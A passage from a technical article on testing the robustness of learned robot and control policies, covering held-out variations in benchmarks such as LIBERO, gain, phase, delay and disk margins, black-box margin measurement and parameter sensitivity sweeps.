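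They tried this on six small control tasks with four algorithms. DeepQ, a close relative of DQN, looked reliable on all six when they tuned it for each task, but with one setting for all the tasks it did worse than random commands on two of them. In some of the simulated studies, switching to a single setting lowered an algorithm's score by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drops were larger for the two algorithms with 72 candidate settings than for the two with 48, as one would expect if tuning for each task favors algorithms with more settings to try.

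Tuning separately for each task also makes the ranking less reliable, because with few runs the best-scoring setting often wins by chance. With three runs per setting, the order of the four algorithms on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum task, was wrong in 47% of simulated studies. Choosing a single setting for all tasks, from three runs per task, gave the correct overall order in all 10,000 simulated studies. The comparison somewhat favors this new method, which used 250 further runs for the final scores and was less consistent on individual tasks.

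Tuning on a few tasks and testing on the rest worked badly here. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two of the six tasks, chosen at random, the ranking depended heavily on which two they drew.

An engineer with one reactor should tune the controller for that reactor. The mistake is to present the result as evidence that the algorithm will work on another reactor without the same effort. Developers can make a similar mistake in policy tests. A developer who saves twenty checkpoints and submits the one with the best battery score has tuned on the battery, even if the battery was never used in training.

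### Interpolation and extrapolation

Hiding the test seeds stops a developer from fitting the controller to particular starting states or noise, but it doesn't separate the test plants from the training plants. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) set out an early scheme for separating them, with three versions of each plant.

In the default version, all parameters have their nominal values. In the random version, the program redraws them before each rollout from a range around those values. In the extreme version, it draws every parameter from outside that range. For a pendulum with a nominal length of 1, the random range is 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme ranges are 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. The mass varies in the same way.

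Training on each of the three versions (default, random and extreme) and testing on each gives nine combinations. Training and testing on the random version measures interpolation, which is performance on plants similar to those in training. Testing outside the training range measures extrapolation. Packer and colleagues computed an extrapolation score from three combinations, listed here with the training version first: default to random, default to extreme and random to extreme. The score is the geometric mean of the three success rates (the cube root of their product), so a single near-zero result lowers it sharply.

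They compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for changing plants, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt concentrates training on the plants where the policy currently does worst. Only RL² gives the policy a memory, which it can use to identify the plant it is controlling. The table shows the percentage of successful rollouts, averaged over six plants.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
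|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Plain training on varied plants did better than three of the four specialised combinations. The exception was EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on every measure and had the best interpolation score of all. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between plants. On the hopper, plain PPO succeeded in 86% of rollouts on the default plant, but its interpolation score was 40% and its extrapolation score 10%.

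The failures of the specialised methods are weaker evidence about generalisation than the table suggests. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2% of rollouts on the default plant, so it had barely learned the task. Every method had the same budget of 15,000 training rollouts, and networks with memory probably need more. Packer and colleagues also tuned each algorithm separately on every version of every plant. The extrapolation score has a further weakness, because two of its three parts come from policies trained on a single plant. Only the random-to-extreme part measures how well policies trained on varied plants perform outside their training range.

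Later results partly support the 2018 finding. Zouitine and colleagues tested two robust methods besides M2TD3, and domain randomisation had a higher average score than both on every robot. One of the two, NR-MDP, trains on the nominal plant against an adversary that interferes with the commands. Even its worst-case scores were below those of ordinary training on the nominal plant. M2TD3 had better worst-case scores than domain randomisation, though, so the choice between them depends on whether the tester cares about the average plant or the worst one. Varied training can also fail completely, as it did on ControlHarbor's hopper, but it is still the baseline that a more elaborate method should have to beat.

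Gu and colleagues similarly distinguish between disturbances present in both training and testing and those that appear only in testing. Their experiments with robust algorithms all used the first kind. Even so, one of those algorithms, OMPO, did much worse on a four-legged robot with varying gravity and wind than without them. A policy that performs poorly under variations it was trained on is unlikely to do better under new ones.

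### Memorised layouts

The clearest evidence that a test can overlap too much with training comes from robot arms. A vision-language-action model is a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs arm movements. Most of these models learn by imitation. LIBERO, a standard test for them, has four suites of ten simulated arm tasks each. The best open models succeed in well over 90% of rollouts.

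Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks used for training, changing only the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see. They built a new test that changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. They ran three models on it, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 rollouts per task.

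Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks nearly always failed when the objects moved or the task changed. When objects were in new positions in the suite that varies the goal, OpenVLA and π0 failed every rollout and π0.5 succeeded in 38%. When the salad dressing was missing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the dressing usually stood and closed on empty air. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

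Such a policy is close to an open-loop controller. It receives new images at every step, but the object's position in them has little influence on where the arm goes. This barely hurts performance on the standard tasks, since the object is always in nearly the same place.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a larger scale in *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark of 10,030 tasks with seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. In a first study of ten models, they found that models with similar standard scores could perform very differently when conditions changed. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the standard tasks and UniVLA 95.2%, but with a changed camera viewpoint they fell to 59.7% and 4.3%, respectively. With a changed starting pose, π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%.

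Not every drop is evidence of memorisation. Some of the camera changes are large, up to twice the original distance, and a policy trained with one fixed camera has had no practice with anything like them. Part of OpenVLA-OFT's apparent robustness comes from a second camera on the wrist, which Fei and colleagues left unchanged. A version without it scored only 16.8% under camera changes.

Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction lowered most models' success rates relatively little. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well even with the instruction deleted. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the arm often still went for the original object. A high score under a variation can therefore mean either that the policy copes with the change or that it ignores the input that changed. To tell the two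 apart, the tester needs a task in which the right action depends on that input.

Newer policies do better, but they still score lower when the tasks are changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, without extra training on the changed tasks. In the suite that varies the goal, its score fell from 97.6% to 75.4%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each policy's change from its own undisturbed performance, because raw scores mix basic skill with robustness.

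### Training on the variations in the test

The obvious way to improve a poor score on LIBERO-Plus is to train on the same kinds of change. Fei and colleagues did this with a version of OpenVLA-OFT. They used the automated process behind their benchmark to produce more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes, then continued training the model on them. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus in per cent.

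| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The total of 79.5% is almost the same as the 80.03% in *RoboSeed*, but the *RoboSeed* score is better evidence of how a policy will handle a change that nobody anticipated, because that policy had not trained on these kinds of change and the other had. LIBERO-Plus scores are hard to interpret or rank without knowing what each policy trained on. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), for example, reached 66.0% with changed starting poses, more than double the retrained policy's result, but only 69.7% with changed camera viewpoints.

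Training on the tested variations is legitimate. If a warehouse's cameras shift by a few degrees over the years, training a controller with shifted cameras is good engineering. Passing the test then shows that the training worked, but not that the controller is robust in general. Cui and colleagues found that the retrained policy beat the original only on the camera changes that its training had covered.

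The cart shows why more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose training varied the motor strength k between 0.8 and 1.2, kept the delay at 0.1 s, and produced policy B from the previous section, with K = 11. The swings die out for every k in that range, so the policy would pass no matter how many new values were tested. But the swings grow if k is 1.5, or if the delay rises to 0.15 s with the nominal motor. Tests that vary only k within its training range can't reveal either failure.

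A tester can hold out new seeds, new values inside the training range, values outside that range, or whole kinds of variation. Each choice supports a broader claim than the one before. *EBench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robots with arms, holds out new values. It varies the background, objects and wording in both training and testing, but the test uses textures, objects and phrasings that never appear in training. A pass shows that the policy did not simply memorise the training items. It doesn't show how the policy would cope with a slower motor, because the motors were not varied in either phase.

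To support a claim about unforeseen changes, the tester has to withhold entire kinds of variation from training. The tester needs more than one kind, since a single one may happen to be easy, and they should affect different parts of the control loop, such as the sensors, the actuators and the plant. If training covered changes in lighting, a change in background is a weak choice because both alter only the image. In *RoboPlayground* (2026), six policies trained on the same demonstrations all generalised unevenly to held-out tasks, depending on whether the change affected the meaning of the instruction, the appearance of the scene or the movements required.

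The rules should also specify whether the policy may learn from the test conditions. The method in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) adapts a policy to a new visual setting with one human demonstration per task. That may be a practical way to install a robot, but the resulting score measures adaptation and should be reported separately from scores for frozen policies.

Held-out variations stop being held out once developers train on them. If a policy fails with a longer delay, the developer will sensibly add delay to the training, and the next version must then be tested on a kind of variation that its developers haven't seen. Somebody other than the developers should therefore choose the held-out kinds and keep a few in reserve.

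## Measuring gain, phase and delay margins

Engineers express a loop's stability margin in three main ways. The gain margin is how much the loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable, the phase margin is how much further its corrections can lag behind the motion, and the delay margin is how much extra delay it can tolerate, in seconds. Each margin covers many physical changes. A stronger motor, a lighter load and a sensor that reads too high all raise the gain, while slow electronics and heavy filtering add lag.

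### The margins of the cart

The cart's closed-loop equation, from the first section, is:

rate of change of x = −k × K × (x as it was T seconds ago)

Suppose an engineer disconnects the controller from the motor and sends the motor a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second. The cart swings back and forth a quarter of a cycle (90°) behind the wave. Its swing is k/ω times as large as the wave, because the cart has less time to travel in each cycle when the frequency is higher. The controller multiplies the measured swing by K, and the delay adds a lag of ωT radians. The returning wave is therefore kK/ω times as large as the one sent and lags it by 90° plus ωT radians.

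The controller also reverses the sign, which amounts to another half cycle. If the lag reaches 180°, the reversal completes a full cycle and the returning wave lines up with the one sent. If it is also the same size, the engineer could reconnect the loop and the swing would sustain itself forever. This happens when ωT = π/2 and ω = kK, so the loop is on the edge of instability when:

k × K × T = π/2 ≈ 1.571

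Below this value the swings die out, and above it they grow. With k = 1, K = 2 and T = 0.1 s, the product is 0.2, so the gain can rise by a factor of 1.571 / 0.2, or about 7.9. Engineers usually express this factor in decibels, as 20 times its base-10 logarithm, so doubling the gain adds 6 dB and a factor of 7.9 is 17.9 dB.

The phase margin is how much more lag it would take to reach 180° at the frequency where the returning wave has its original size. For the cart, that frequency is 2 rad/s. The lag there is 90° + 11.5° = 101.5°, so the phase margin is 78.5°. The delay margin is the extra delay that would add this much lag. At 2 rad/s, 78.5° (1.371 radians) corresponds to a delay of 0.685 s.

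The table also includes policies A and B from the section on pass conditions. Its last row gives the disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

| | K = 2 | Policy A, K = 4 | Policy B, K = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | 7.9 (17.9 dB) | 3.9 (11.9 dB) | 1.4 (3.1 dB) |
| Phase margin | 78.5° | 67.1° | 27.0° |
| Delay margin | 0.685 s | 0.293 s | 0.043 s |
| Disk margin α | 1.40 | 1.03 | 0.29 |

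Policies A and B had returns within about 1% of each other, but B becomes unstable with 43 ms of extra delay, while A tolerates almost seven times as much. Fast loops generally have small delay margins because the same delay is a larger fraction of a cycle at a higher frequency.

Many loops also have a lower gain limit. A weak motor only makes the cart slower, but a controller balancing a pole has to push hard enough to keep the pole from falling. For plants like the pole, the tester has to find how far the gain can drop as well as how far it can rise.

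### When gain and phase change together

The gain margin is measured with the phase at its nominal value, and the phase margin with the gain at its nominal value, but real changes often affect both. If policy B's gain rises by 25%, its phase margin shrinks from 27° to 11°. An extra lag of 15° would then make the loop unstable, although the loop would stay stable under either change alone. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* points out that a loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable under an arbitrarily small change in both.

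The disk margin covers such cases by multiplying the loop's response by a complex number f, whose size is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase:

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), for every complex δ with |δ| < α

For small enough α, the possible values of f fill a disk that contains f = 1, which means no change. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the disk. The skew σ shifts the disk towards increases or decreases in gain. When σ = 0, the disk allows the gain to rise and fall by the same factor, such as doubling and halving.

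With σ = 0, the loop tolerates any gain factor between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α) if the phase doesn't change, and any phase change up to 2 arctan(α/2) if the gain doesn't. α is the smallest value of 2|1 + L| / |1 − L| over all frequencies, where L is the loop's response, a complex number for each frequency that gives the size and lag of the returning wave.

*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) gives the example of a loop with a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1°. The loop's disk margin is 0.46, which guarantees stability for gain factors between 0.63 and 1.59 and for phase changes up to 25.8°. These limits are stricter than necessary if only the gain or only the phase changes, since the gain alone could rise by a factor of 3.6. But the disk margin also guarantees stability for every combination of gain and phase changes in the disk.

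The choice of margin can change whether a controller passes. Policy B meets separate limits of 3 dB for gain margin and 20° for phase margin. A disk margin of 0.353 guarantees about the same gain and phase margins, but policy B's disk margin is only 0.29, so it fails the joint requirement.

### How much margin to require

A common target is for the loop to stay stable when its gain doubles or halves, which is a margin of 6 dB in each direction. Policy A would meet this target, but policy B would not. Sarhadi (2025) reports in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* that experienced engineers apply this test, or a stricter one, to nonlinear loops at their operating points. They also use it as an acceptance test in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects the real control computer to a simulated plant.

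For delay, some textbooks require only that the margin exceed one sampling period, the time between one measurement and the next. Sarhadi considers this too lenient now that computers sample so fast, and suggests a margin of around 10% of the rise time. Policy B easily meets this rule because its rise time is only 0.07 s. A delay requirement therefore can't replace a gain requirement.

In a regulated industry, the limits should come from the standard that governs the vehicle. For US military aircraft, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced a 1975 specification, MIL-F-9490D. The department issued the new document as inactive for new designs and directed designers to the industry standard SAE AS94900. The 2008 document covers piloted aircraft, so the developer of an uncrewed one has to establish which limits apply. For civil transport aircraft, *Stability Margins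 of Neural Network Controllers* cites the Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness standards as a source of margin requirements.

### Testing a policy as a black box

The formulas above need a linear controller, but the tester can also measure a margin by running the loop. This method treats the policy as a black box and needs only access to its inputs and outputs. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, describe the test. To change the gain, the tester multiplies every command by a factor κ before it reaches the plant. To add delay, the tester gives the policy an old measurement in place of the current one. The procedure, extended to larger signals, is:

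1. Start the plant near an operating point and confirm that the unmodified loop passes.
2. Raise κ in coarse steps until the loop meets a stated failure condition.
3. Bisect: test halfway between the last pass and the first failure, and repeat until the gap is small enough.
4. Do the same with κ falling below 1, and with added delay.
5. Repeat everything from other operating points and with larger starting errors or target changes.

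Bisection can find the largest tolerable delay among 1,000 candidates in about ten tests, although each test may need several rollouts because of noise. The method assumes that once the loop fails, it keeps failing as the change grows. The coarse steps give some protection if this assumption is wrong.

The failure condition needs care because a rollout can end before an unstable controller fails. Turchetta and colleagues tested controllers for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm balances upright. Each run lasted 5 s and passed if, throughout the last second, the arm stayed within 8° of its target and the pendulum within 4° of vertical. A controller had to pass five runs at each gain or delay. Some controllers that appeared stable still failed in longer simulations, because a slowly growing swing can stay within these limits for 5 s. The tester should therefore repeat the runs just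 inside the measured margin with a much longer rollout.

Where the multiplier goes also matters. If the motor has a speed limit, a multiplier before the limit imitates a controller that commands too much, and the motor still can't exceed its limit. A multiplier after the limit imitates a stronger motor. On a plant with several actuators, the tester should scale each command separately and all of them together, since a fault in one motor can be worse than the same fault in all.

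Turchetta and colleagues used these measurements to choose controllers, and their results suggest that margins measured in simulation can predict behaviour on hardware. They tuned five controllers for return alone, five for return and delay margin, and five for return and lower gain margin (how far the commands can weaken). They ran each controller five times on the real pendulum in each of four conditions.

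| Tuned in simulation for | Unchanged pendulum | Motor noise | Sensor noise | 2 g heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return alone | 80% fell | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Return and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Return and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin did better partly because its estimates were less noisy. The controllers were linear rules with four adjustable numbers, so the experiment supports the measuring method but provides little evidence about how well it works for a large network.

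### Linearising the policy, and why signal size matters

The engineer can avoid a black-box test by calculating the slope of the network at the operating point, linearising the plant there too, and applying the formulas for linear loops. This takes seconds and also gives the disk margin, which is hard to measure with rollouts. But the engineer needs the network's weights and a model of the plant. A network of ReLU units may also have different slopes on the two sides of the operating point, and then no single linear rule describes it near that point.

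In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, Wafi (2026) warns against applying a linear margin formula directly to a network. The formula applies only to a justified linearisation around an equilibrium, a state where the plant can rest. The resulting margin describes small movements around that state.

The loop can behave differently in larger movements. Suppose a network commands 2 m/s per metre of error while the cart is within 10 cm of the target, and each further metre of error adds 20 m/s. If the cart starts 5 cm away, the network acts exactly like the linear rule with K = 2, and both the linearisation and a black-box test give a gain margin of 7.9 (17.9 dB). If the cart starts 1 m away, it swings about 1.3 m past the target, then about 1.6 m past it the other way, and the swings keep growing, so the loop has no gain margin for movements this large.

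A limit on the command has the opposite effect on the cart. Once the policy reaches its limit, a larger error no longer produces a stronger correction, so the effective gain falls as the swings grow. If the tester raises κ past the small-signal margin, the swings grow until the limit stops their growth, and the cart then oscillates at a fixed amplitude. This loop would pass a test that counted only unbounded growth in position as failure, so the failure condition should specify a box. On a plant that needs a minimum correction, the same limit can cause failure after a large disturbance, as when a balanced pole falls over.

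Very small signals can also give misleading results. Wafi simulated a valve that sticks until the commanded change exceeds a friction threshold, so the controller has no effect below that threshold. The tester should therefore use several signal sizes that cover the range expected in service, and report the smallest margin with the signal size and operating point at which it occurred.

Sarhadi's results show how much test conditions can change the measured margins. He designed controllers to steer an underwater vehicle and measured their margins in two tests. The first was a small turn under nominal conditions. The second was a 20° turn with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, dynamics missing from the design model, a disturbance and noise. PD control is PID control without the accumulated-error term. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a model to plan the next commands. DDPG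 is the only learned controller in the table.

| Controller | Gain margin, small test | Gain margin, hard test | Delay margin, small test | Delay margin, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 69.6 dB | unstable | 0.22 s | unstable |
| PD with low gain | 71.0 dB | 3.5 dB | 0.26 s | 0.25 s |
| MPC without constraints | 7.5 dB | 3.0 dB | 1.96 s | 1.93 s |
| DDPG | 31.5 dB | 18.0 dB | 0.41 s | 0.41 s |

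The PD controller had one of the two largest gain margins in the small test but became unstable in the hard one. The learned policy also lost much of its gain margin but still had by far the largest. The delay margins of the controllers that remained stable hardly changed. Because the second test changed several things at once, the drop in gain margin can't be attributed to signal size alone.

Agyei and colleagues found a similar reversal on a nonlinear model of the same kind of vehicle. In a small turn, the classical LQI controller had the largest gain and delay margins, 25.3 dB and 0.69 s, compared with 13.3 to 16.5 dB and 0.32 to 0.42 s for the four learned policies. In a larger turn with rudder limits, missing dynamics, a disturbance and noise, LQI's oscillations grew without bound, while all four learned policies settled. LQI kept accumulating the error while the rudder was at its limit,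 a problem called windup, and this controller lacked the standard remedies for it. A small-signal margin can't reveal windup because the rudder never reaches its limit.

### Learned and classical margins on two masses and a spring

Agyei and colleagues also measured margins on the two-mass-spring plant, a benchmark that control engineers have used since 1992. A motor pushes the first of two equal masses, a spring connects it to the second, and the controller positions the second mass. With the masses and the spring constant all set to 1 in matching units, the masses tend to oscillate against each other at about 1.4 rad/s. The second mass's response to a push reverses direction above this frequency, so a push that would slow a gradual drift can feed a faster oscillation.

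| Controller | Gain margin | Equivalent gain factor | Delay margin | Rise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 21.15 dB | 11.4 | 0.17 s | 1.4 s |
| DDPG | 1.43 dB | 1.18 | 0.25 s | 2.3 s |
| PPO | 1.95 dB | 1.25 | 0.35 s | 1.9 s |
| TD-MPC2 | 2.45 dB | 1.33 | 0.48 s | 2.1 s |
| TD3 | 2.85 dB | 1.39 | 0.52 s | 2.5 s |

None of the learned policies comes close to the usual 6 dB gain margin. By these figures, a motor 18% stronger than nominal would destabilise the DDPG policy, and two motors can realistically differ by that much. All four policies had settled on the nominal plant, so their step responses did not show how small their gain margins were.

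For delay, the order reverses, and every learned policy tolerates more than LQI. This is probably because LQI rises fastest on the two-mass-spring plant, and a faster loop usually tolerates less delay. The two other simulated plants, the chemical reactor and the underwater vehicle, fit this explanation. LQI is the slowest controller on both and has the largest delay margin, 1.70 s on the reactor compared with 0.70 to 1.61 s for the learned policies. The two-mass-spring result therefore doesn't show that learned policies generally handle delay better. LQI has the largest gain margin on all three plants.

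The learned policies' exact margins are less certain than they appear in the table. Agyei and colleagues define both margins with the frequency-response formulas for linear loops, but their paper doesn't explain how they applied these formulas to neural networks. If they linearised each policy at the target, the values hold only for small movements. If they instead inserted gains and delays, the values depend on the signal size, the length of the rollouts and the failure condition. A test report should state the method along with the margin.

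### Fast dynamics missing from the model

Simulators often leave out the fastest parts of a machine, such as the time a motor's current takes to build up. At low frequencies, an omitted lag acts much like a small delay. It has little effect on a slow controller but can make an aggressive one unstable.

Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much slower a controller must be to keep its margins when the plant contains such a lag. Their plant is a motor whose angle the controller sets, with a main time constant of 1 s and a second, shorter time constant τ that the controller's design doesn't account for. A time constant is the time a simple lag takes to complete 63% of its response to a step input.

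The study compared two ways of learning a controller from data. The model-free method directly estimates the long-run cost of each command and picks the command with the lowest cost. The model-based method first fits a model of the plant and then calculates the best controller for that model. Both controllers received measurements of the angle and angular speed but not of the neglected lag.

To compare the controllers fairly, Svedlund and colleagues held them all to the same minimum margins. They required that the feedback never amplify a disturbance by more than 1.7 times at any frequency, which guarantees a gain margin of at least 7.7 dB and a phase margin of at least 34°. They also capped the amplification from the target to the output at 1.3. They then lowered the penalty on large commands to make each controller as fast as these limits allowed. The table shows the shortest rise time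 for each controller.

| Neglected time constant τ | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |
| 0.01 s | 2.97 s | 0.31 s |
| 0.02 s | 5.14 s | 0.46 s |
| 0.05 s | 23.0 s | 0.64 s |
| 0.1 s | 54.2 s | 1.11 s |
| 0.2 s | 71.9 s | 2.15 s |

With no neglected lag, the two methods gave the same rise time. With a neglected lag of 0.1 s, the model-free controller's rise time was almost 50 times as long as the model-based controller's. Even a lag of 0.01 s, a tenth of the time between two measurements, made the model-free controller more than 13 times slower than it was with no lag. Filtering high frequencies out of the measurements and commands reduced this slowdown considerably.

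This is the linear-quadratic case, with a linear plant, a cost made of squared errors and squared commands, and a controller that is a linear rule. It involves no neural network, so the factor of 50 doesn't carry over to policies from deep reinforcement learning. But the experiment shows that learning from data doesn't by itself protect against dynamics that don't show up in the measurements.

The model-free loops also violated bisection's assumption that stability changes only once across the range. Some were unstable with a low penalty on commands and with a higher one but stable in between, so a tester who tried only the two ends would have concluded that no setting worked.

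Testers can look for this weakness directly by inserting a fast lag or resonance between the policy and the plant, just as they insert a multiplier. Sarhadi, like Agyei and colleagues, used a resonance at 15 rad/s modelled on a well-known 1985 example in which neglected dynamics destabilised adaptive controllers.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

Training a controller to near the best possible return does not guarantee that it will be robust. John Doyle showed in 1978 that even an optimal controller can have an arbitrarily small margin. His example is an LQG problem, in which a linear plant has noisy, incomplete measurements and the controller has to minimise a quadratic cost. The optimal controller estimates the plant's full state from the measurements and acts on the estimate. Theory would guarantee good margins if the controller could measure the full state exactly, but this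 guarantee is lost when it relies on an estimate.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) recalculated Doyle's example for a controller that acts ten times a second. With the optimal controller, the loop is stable only for gain factors between 0.9802 and 1.0007, so a gain increase of 0.1% makes it unstable. The phase margin is 0.07°.

They then solved the same problem with a simple form of reinforcement learning, training a policy with four adjustable parameters from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy's cost was 8.3% above the optimum. It was stable for gain factors between 0.9633 and 1.0109, with a phase margin of 0.331°. These margins are slightly better than the optimal controller's but still too small to be useful in practice. In this case, further training towards the optimum would have made the policy less robust. Venkataraman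 and Seiler calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from rollouts, so noise in the reward estimates can't explain the result.

In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, controllers with similar costs had very different margins. The costs from 25 training runs were all between 0.0075 and 0.0085, near the optimum of 0.0072, but the gain increase guaranteed by the disk margin ranged from 1.3% in the worst run to 31% in the best.

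Venkataraman and Seiler recovered some margin by multiplying the commands during training by a random factor drawn from ranges as wide as 0.6 to 1.4. On average, wider ranges gave larger disk margins but worse performance, so the designer can choose how much performance to trade for robustness. Adding more random disturbances does not have the same effect. In Doyle's example, optimising for stronger disturbances makes the margins smaller, because a disturbance enters from outside while a gain error changes the loop itself.

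### Certifying a disk margin for a network

A black-box test can't rule out failures at untested gains or signal sizes. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* describes a way to prove a disk margin for a network that controls a linear plant, and to keep the proof valid throughout training.

The method separates the plant and the network's weights, which are linear, from the parts of the loop that are harder to handle. These are the network's activation functions, such as tanh, and the unknown change in gain and phase. The proof replaces each of them with an inequality. The output of tanh always lies between zero and its input, and the size of the unknown change is at most α.

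Software then searches for an energy-like function of the loop's state that can't increase as long as the inequalities hold. For a fixed network, this means solving a matrix inequality, which standard solvers can do. If the software finds such a function, the loop has a disk margin of at least α. Bisection on α gives the largest margin the method can certify. Because the inequality for tanh holds for every input, the certificate isn't restricted to small signals, as a linearisation is. It also covers changes that vary with time.

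Training alternates between improving the reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning step and checking whether the new network still has the required margin. If the check fails, the program moves the weights to the closest values in a set that it can certify.

The experiment with the flexible rod on a cart required a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees a gain margin of at least 3 dB and a phase margin of at least 20°. Over three training runs, the certified network averaged a reward of 2250 and two networks without the requirement averaged about 3000, so the requirement reduced the reward by about a quarter.

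The experiment did not establish the margins of the two unconstrained networks, so they may have been adequate. The method can also reject a network that is robust enough, because many functions besides tanh satisfy its inequalities. Some of the lost reward may therefore be due to the proof technique rather than to robustness.

A 3 dB guarantee is also modest, only half the usual 6 dB target. The certificate applies to a simplified plant with a rigid rod, while training and evaluation used the flexible one, so it carries over only if the rod's bending is among the changes the disk allows. The simulation also limited the force to 20 N, and the certified model has no such limit. The engineer still has to show that the model is close enough to the machine for the proof to apply.

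## Varying one parameter at a time

A stability margin marks the point where a loop becomes unstable, but performance usually declines well before that. Policy A's cart stays stable until the delay reaches 0.39 s, but at 0.15 s it already overshoots by 12 cm, exceeding the 10 cm limit in its pass conditions. To find such declines, the tester changes one parameter in steps and plots the results as a sensitivity curve.

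### Setting ranges and levels

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the parameters that can differ between the nominal plant and the real one.
2. Set a range for each from measured tolerances, wear and operating conditions.
3. Divide the range into severity levels, starting with changes small enough that the controller should pass.
4. Run the same tasks at every level, with the same starting states and test seeds and all other parameters at their nominal values.
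5. Plot the pass rate, or another measure from the pass conditions, against the parameter.

Data sheets give some tolerances, old machines show the effects of wear, and service logs record loads and delays. *Robust Navigation of a Soft Growing Robot by Exploiting Contact* (2019) suggests measuring manufacturing errors across many finished robots. Engineers can also compare the paths of a sample of robots with the predicted paths, which captures errors in the model as well.

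*Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) reports an object-carrying humanoid's success in five payload bands from 0.1 to 5 kg. This sweep covers the weights of the real test objects, which ranged from 0.11 to 4.99 kg.

Many studies instead vary parameters over round multiples of their nominal values. *LEOC* (Zhang and Capel, 2020) varied mass and gravity from 50% to 500% of their training values, and *Learning to Adapt* (Cao, Shen and Quan, 2026) trained on cars and drones with parameters within 50% of nominal. Round ranges make methods easier to compare, but no cart will experience five times normal gravity, so failing at that value is no reason to reject a controller.

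Severity levels are easier to interpret if they start from a physical value. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) assigns each joint of an arm a nominal friction, flexibility and backlash (free play in the gears), then multiplies these values by severity factors. The nominal backlash in the first four joints, for example, is about 0.05° either way.

A change in one parameter has no natural equivalent in another. *HLO-AMP* (2026) tested a humanoid that carries boxes. Tripling the range of box masses halved its success rate, while changing the box dimensions by 30% lowered it by 25 to 35%. The paper ranks dimensions as the more sensitive parameter, which is reasonable if sensitivity is measured per percentage point of change. But in a warehouse where boxes are nearly the same size and their masses vary widely, mass would matter more.

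Reusing the starting states and seeds lets the tester compare each rollout under the changed parameter with its unchanged counterpart. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboCasa-Shift* for a policy performing household tasks. Turning the camera by up to 2° left the success rate the same, but the outcome changed in 8 of 80 pairs, four from success to failure and four from failure to success. An unchanged success rate therefore doesn't show that the policy was insensitive to the change.

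### Summarising a curve

Suppose two walking robots carry an extra load, given as a share of the robot's own mass. These invented figures are the percentages of rollouts they pass:

| Extra load | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 100 | 99 | 97 | 92 | 40 | 5 |
| Policy D | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 80 |

Four common summaries split evenly between them:

| Summary | Definition | Policy C | Policy D | Better |
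|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a level | pass rate at 30% extra load | 92% | 84% | C |
| Area under the curve | average height of the curve from 0 to 50% | 76.1% | 85.0% | D |
| Largest variation still passed | last level before the pass rate first drops below 90% | 30% | 0% | C |
| Loss relative to nominal | drop at 30% load, divided by the nominal pass rate | 8.0% | 6.7% | D |

The trapezoidal rule gives the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. *ARB4WM* (2026) uses this rule and divides the area by the width of the range. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* uses a stricter version. It runs 100 rollouts at each parameter value and plots the 10th percentile of the returns, so a good average doesn't mask occasional bad failures.

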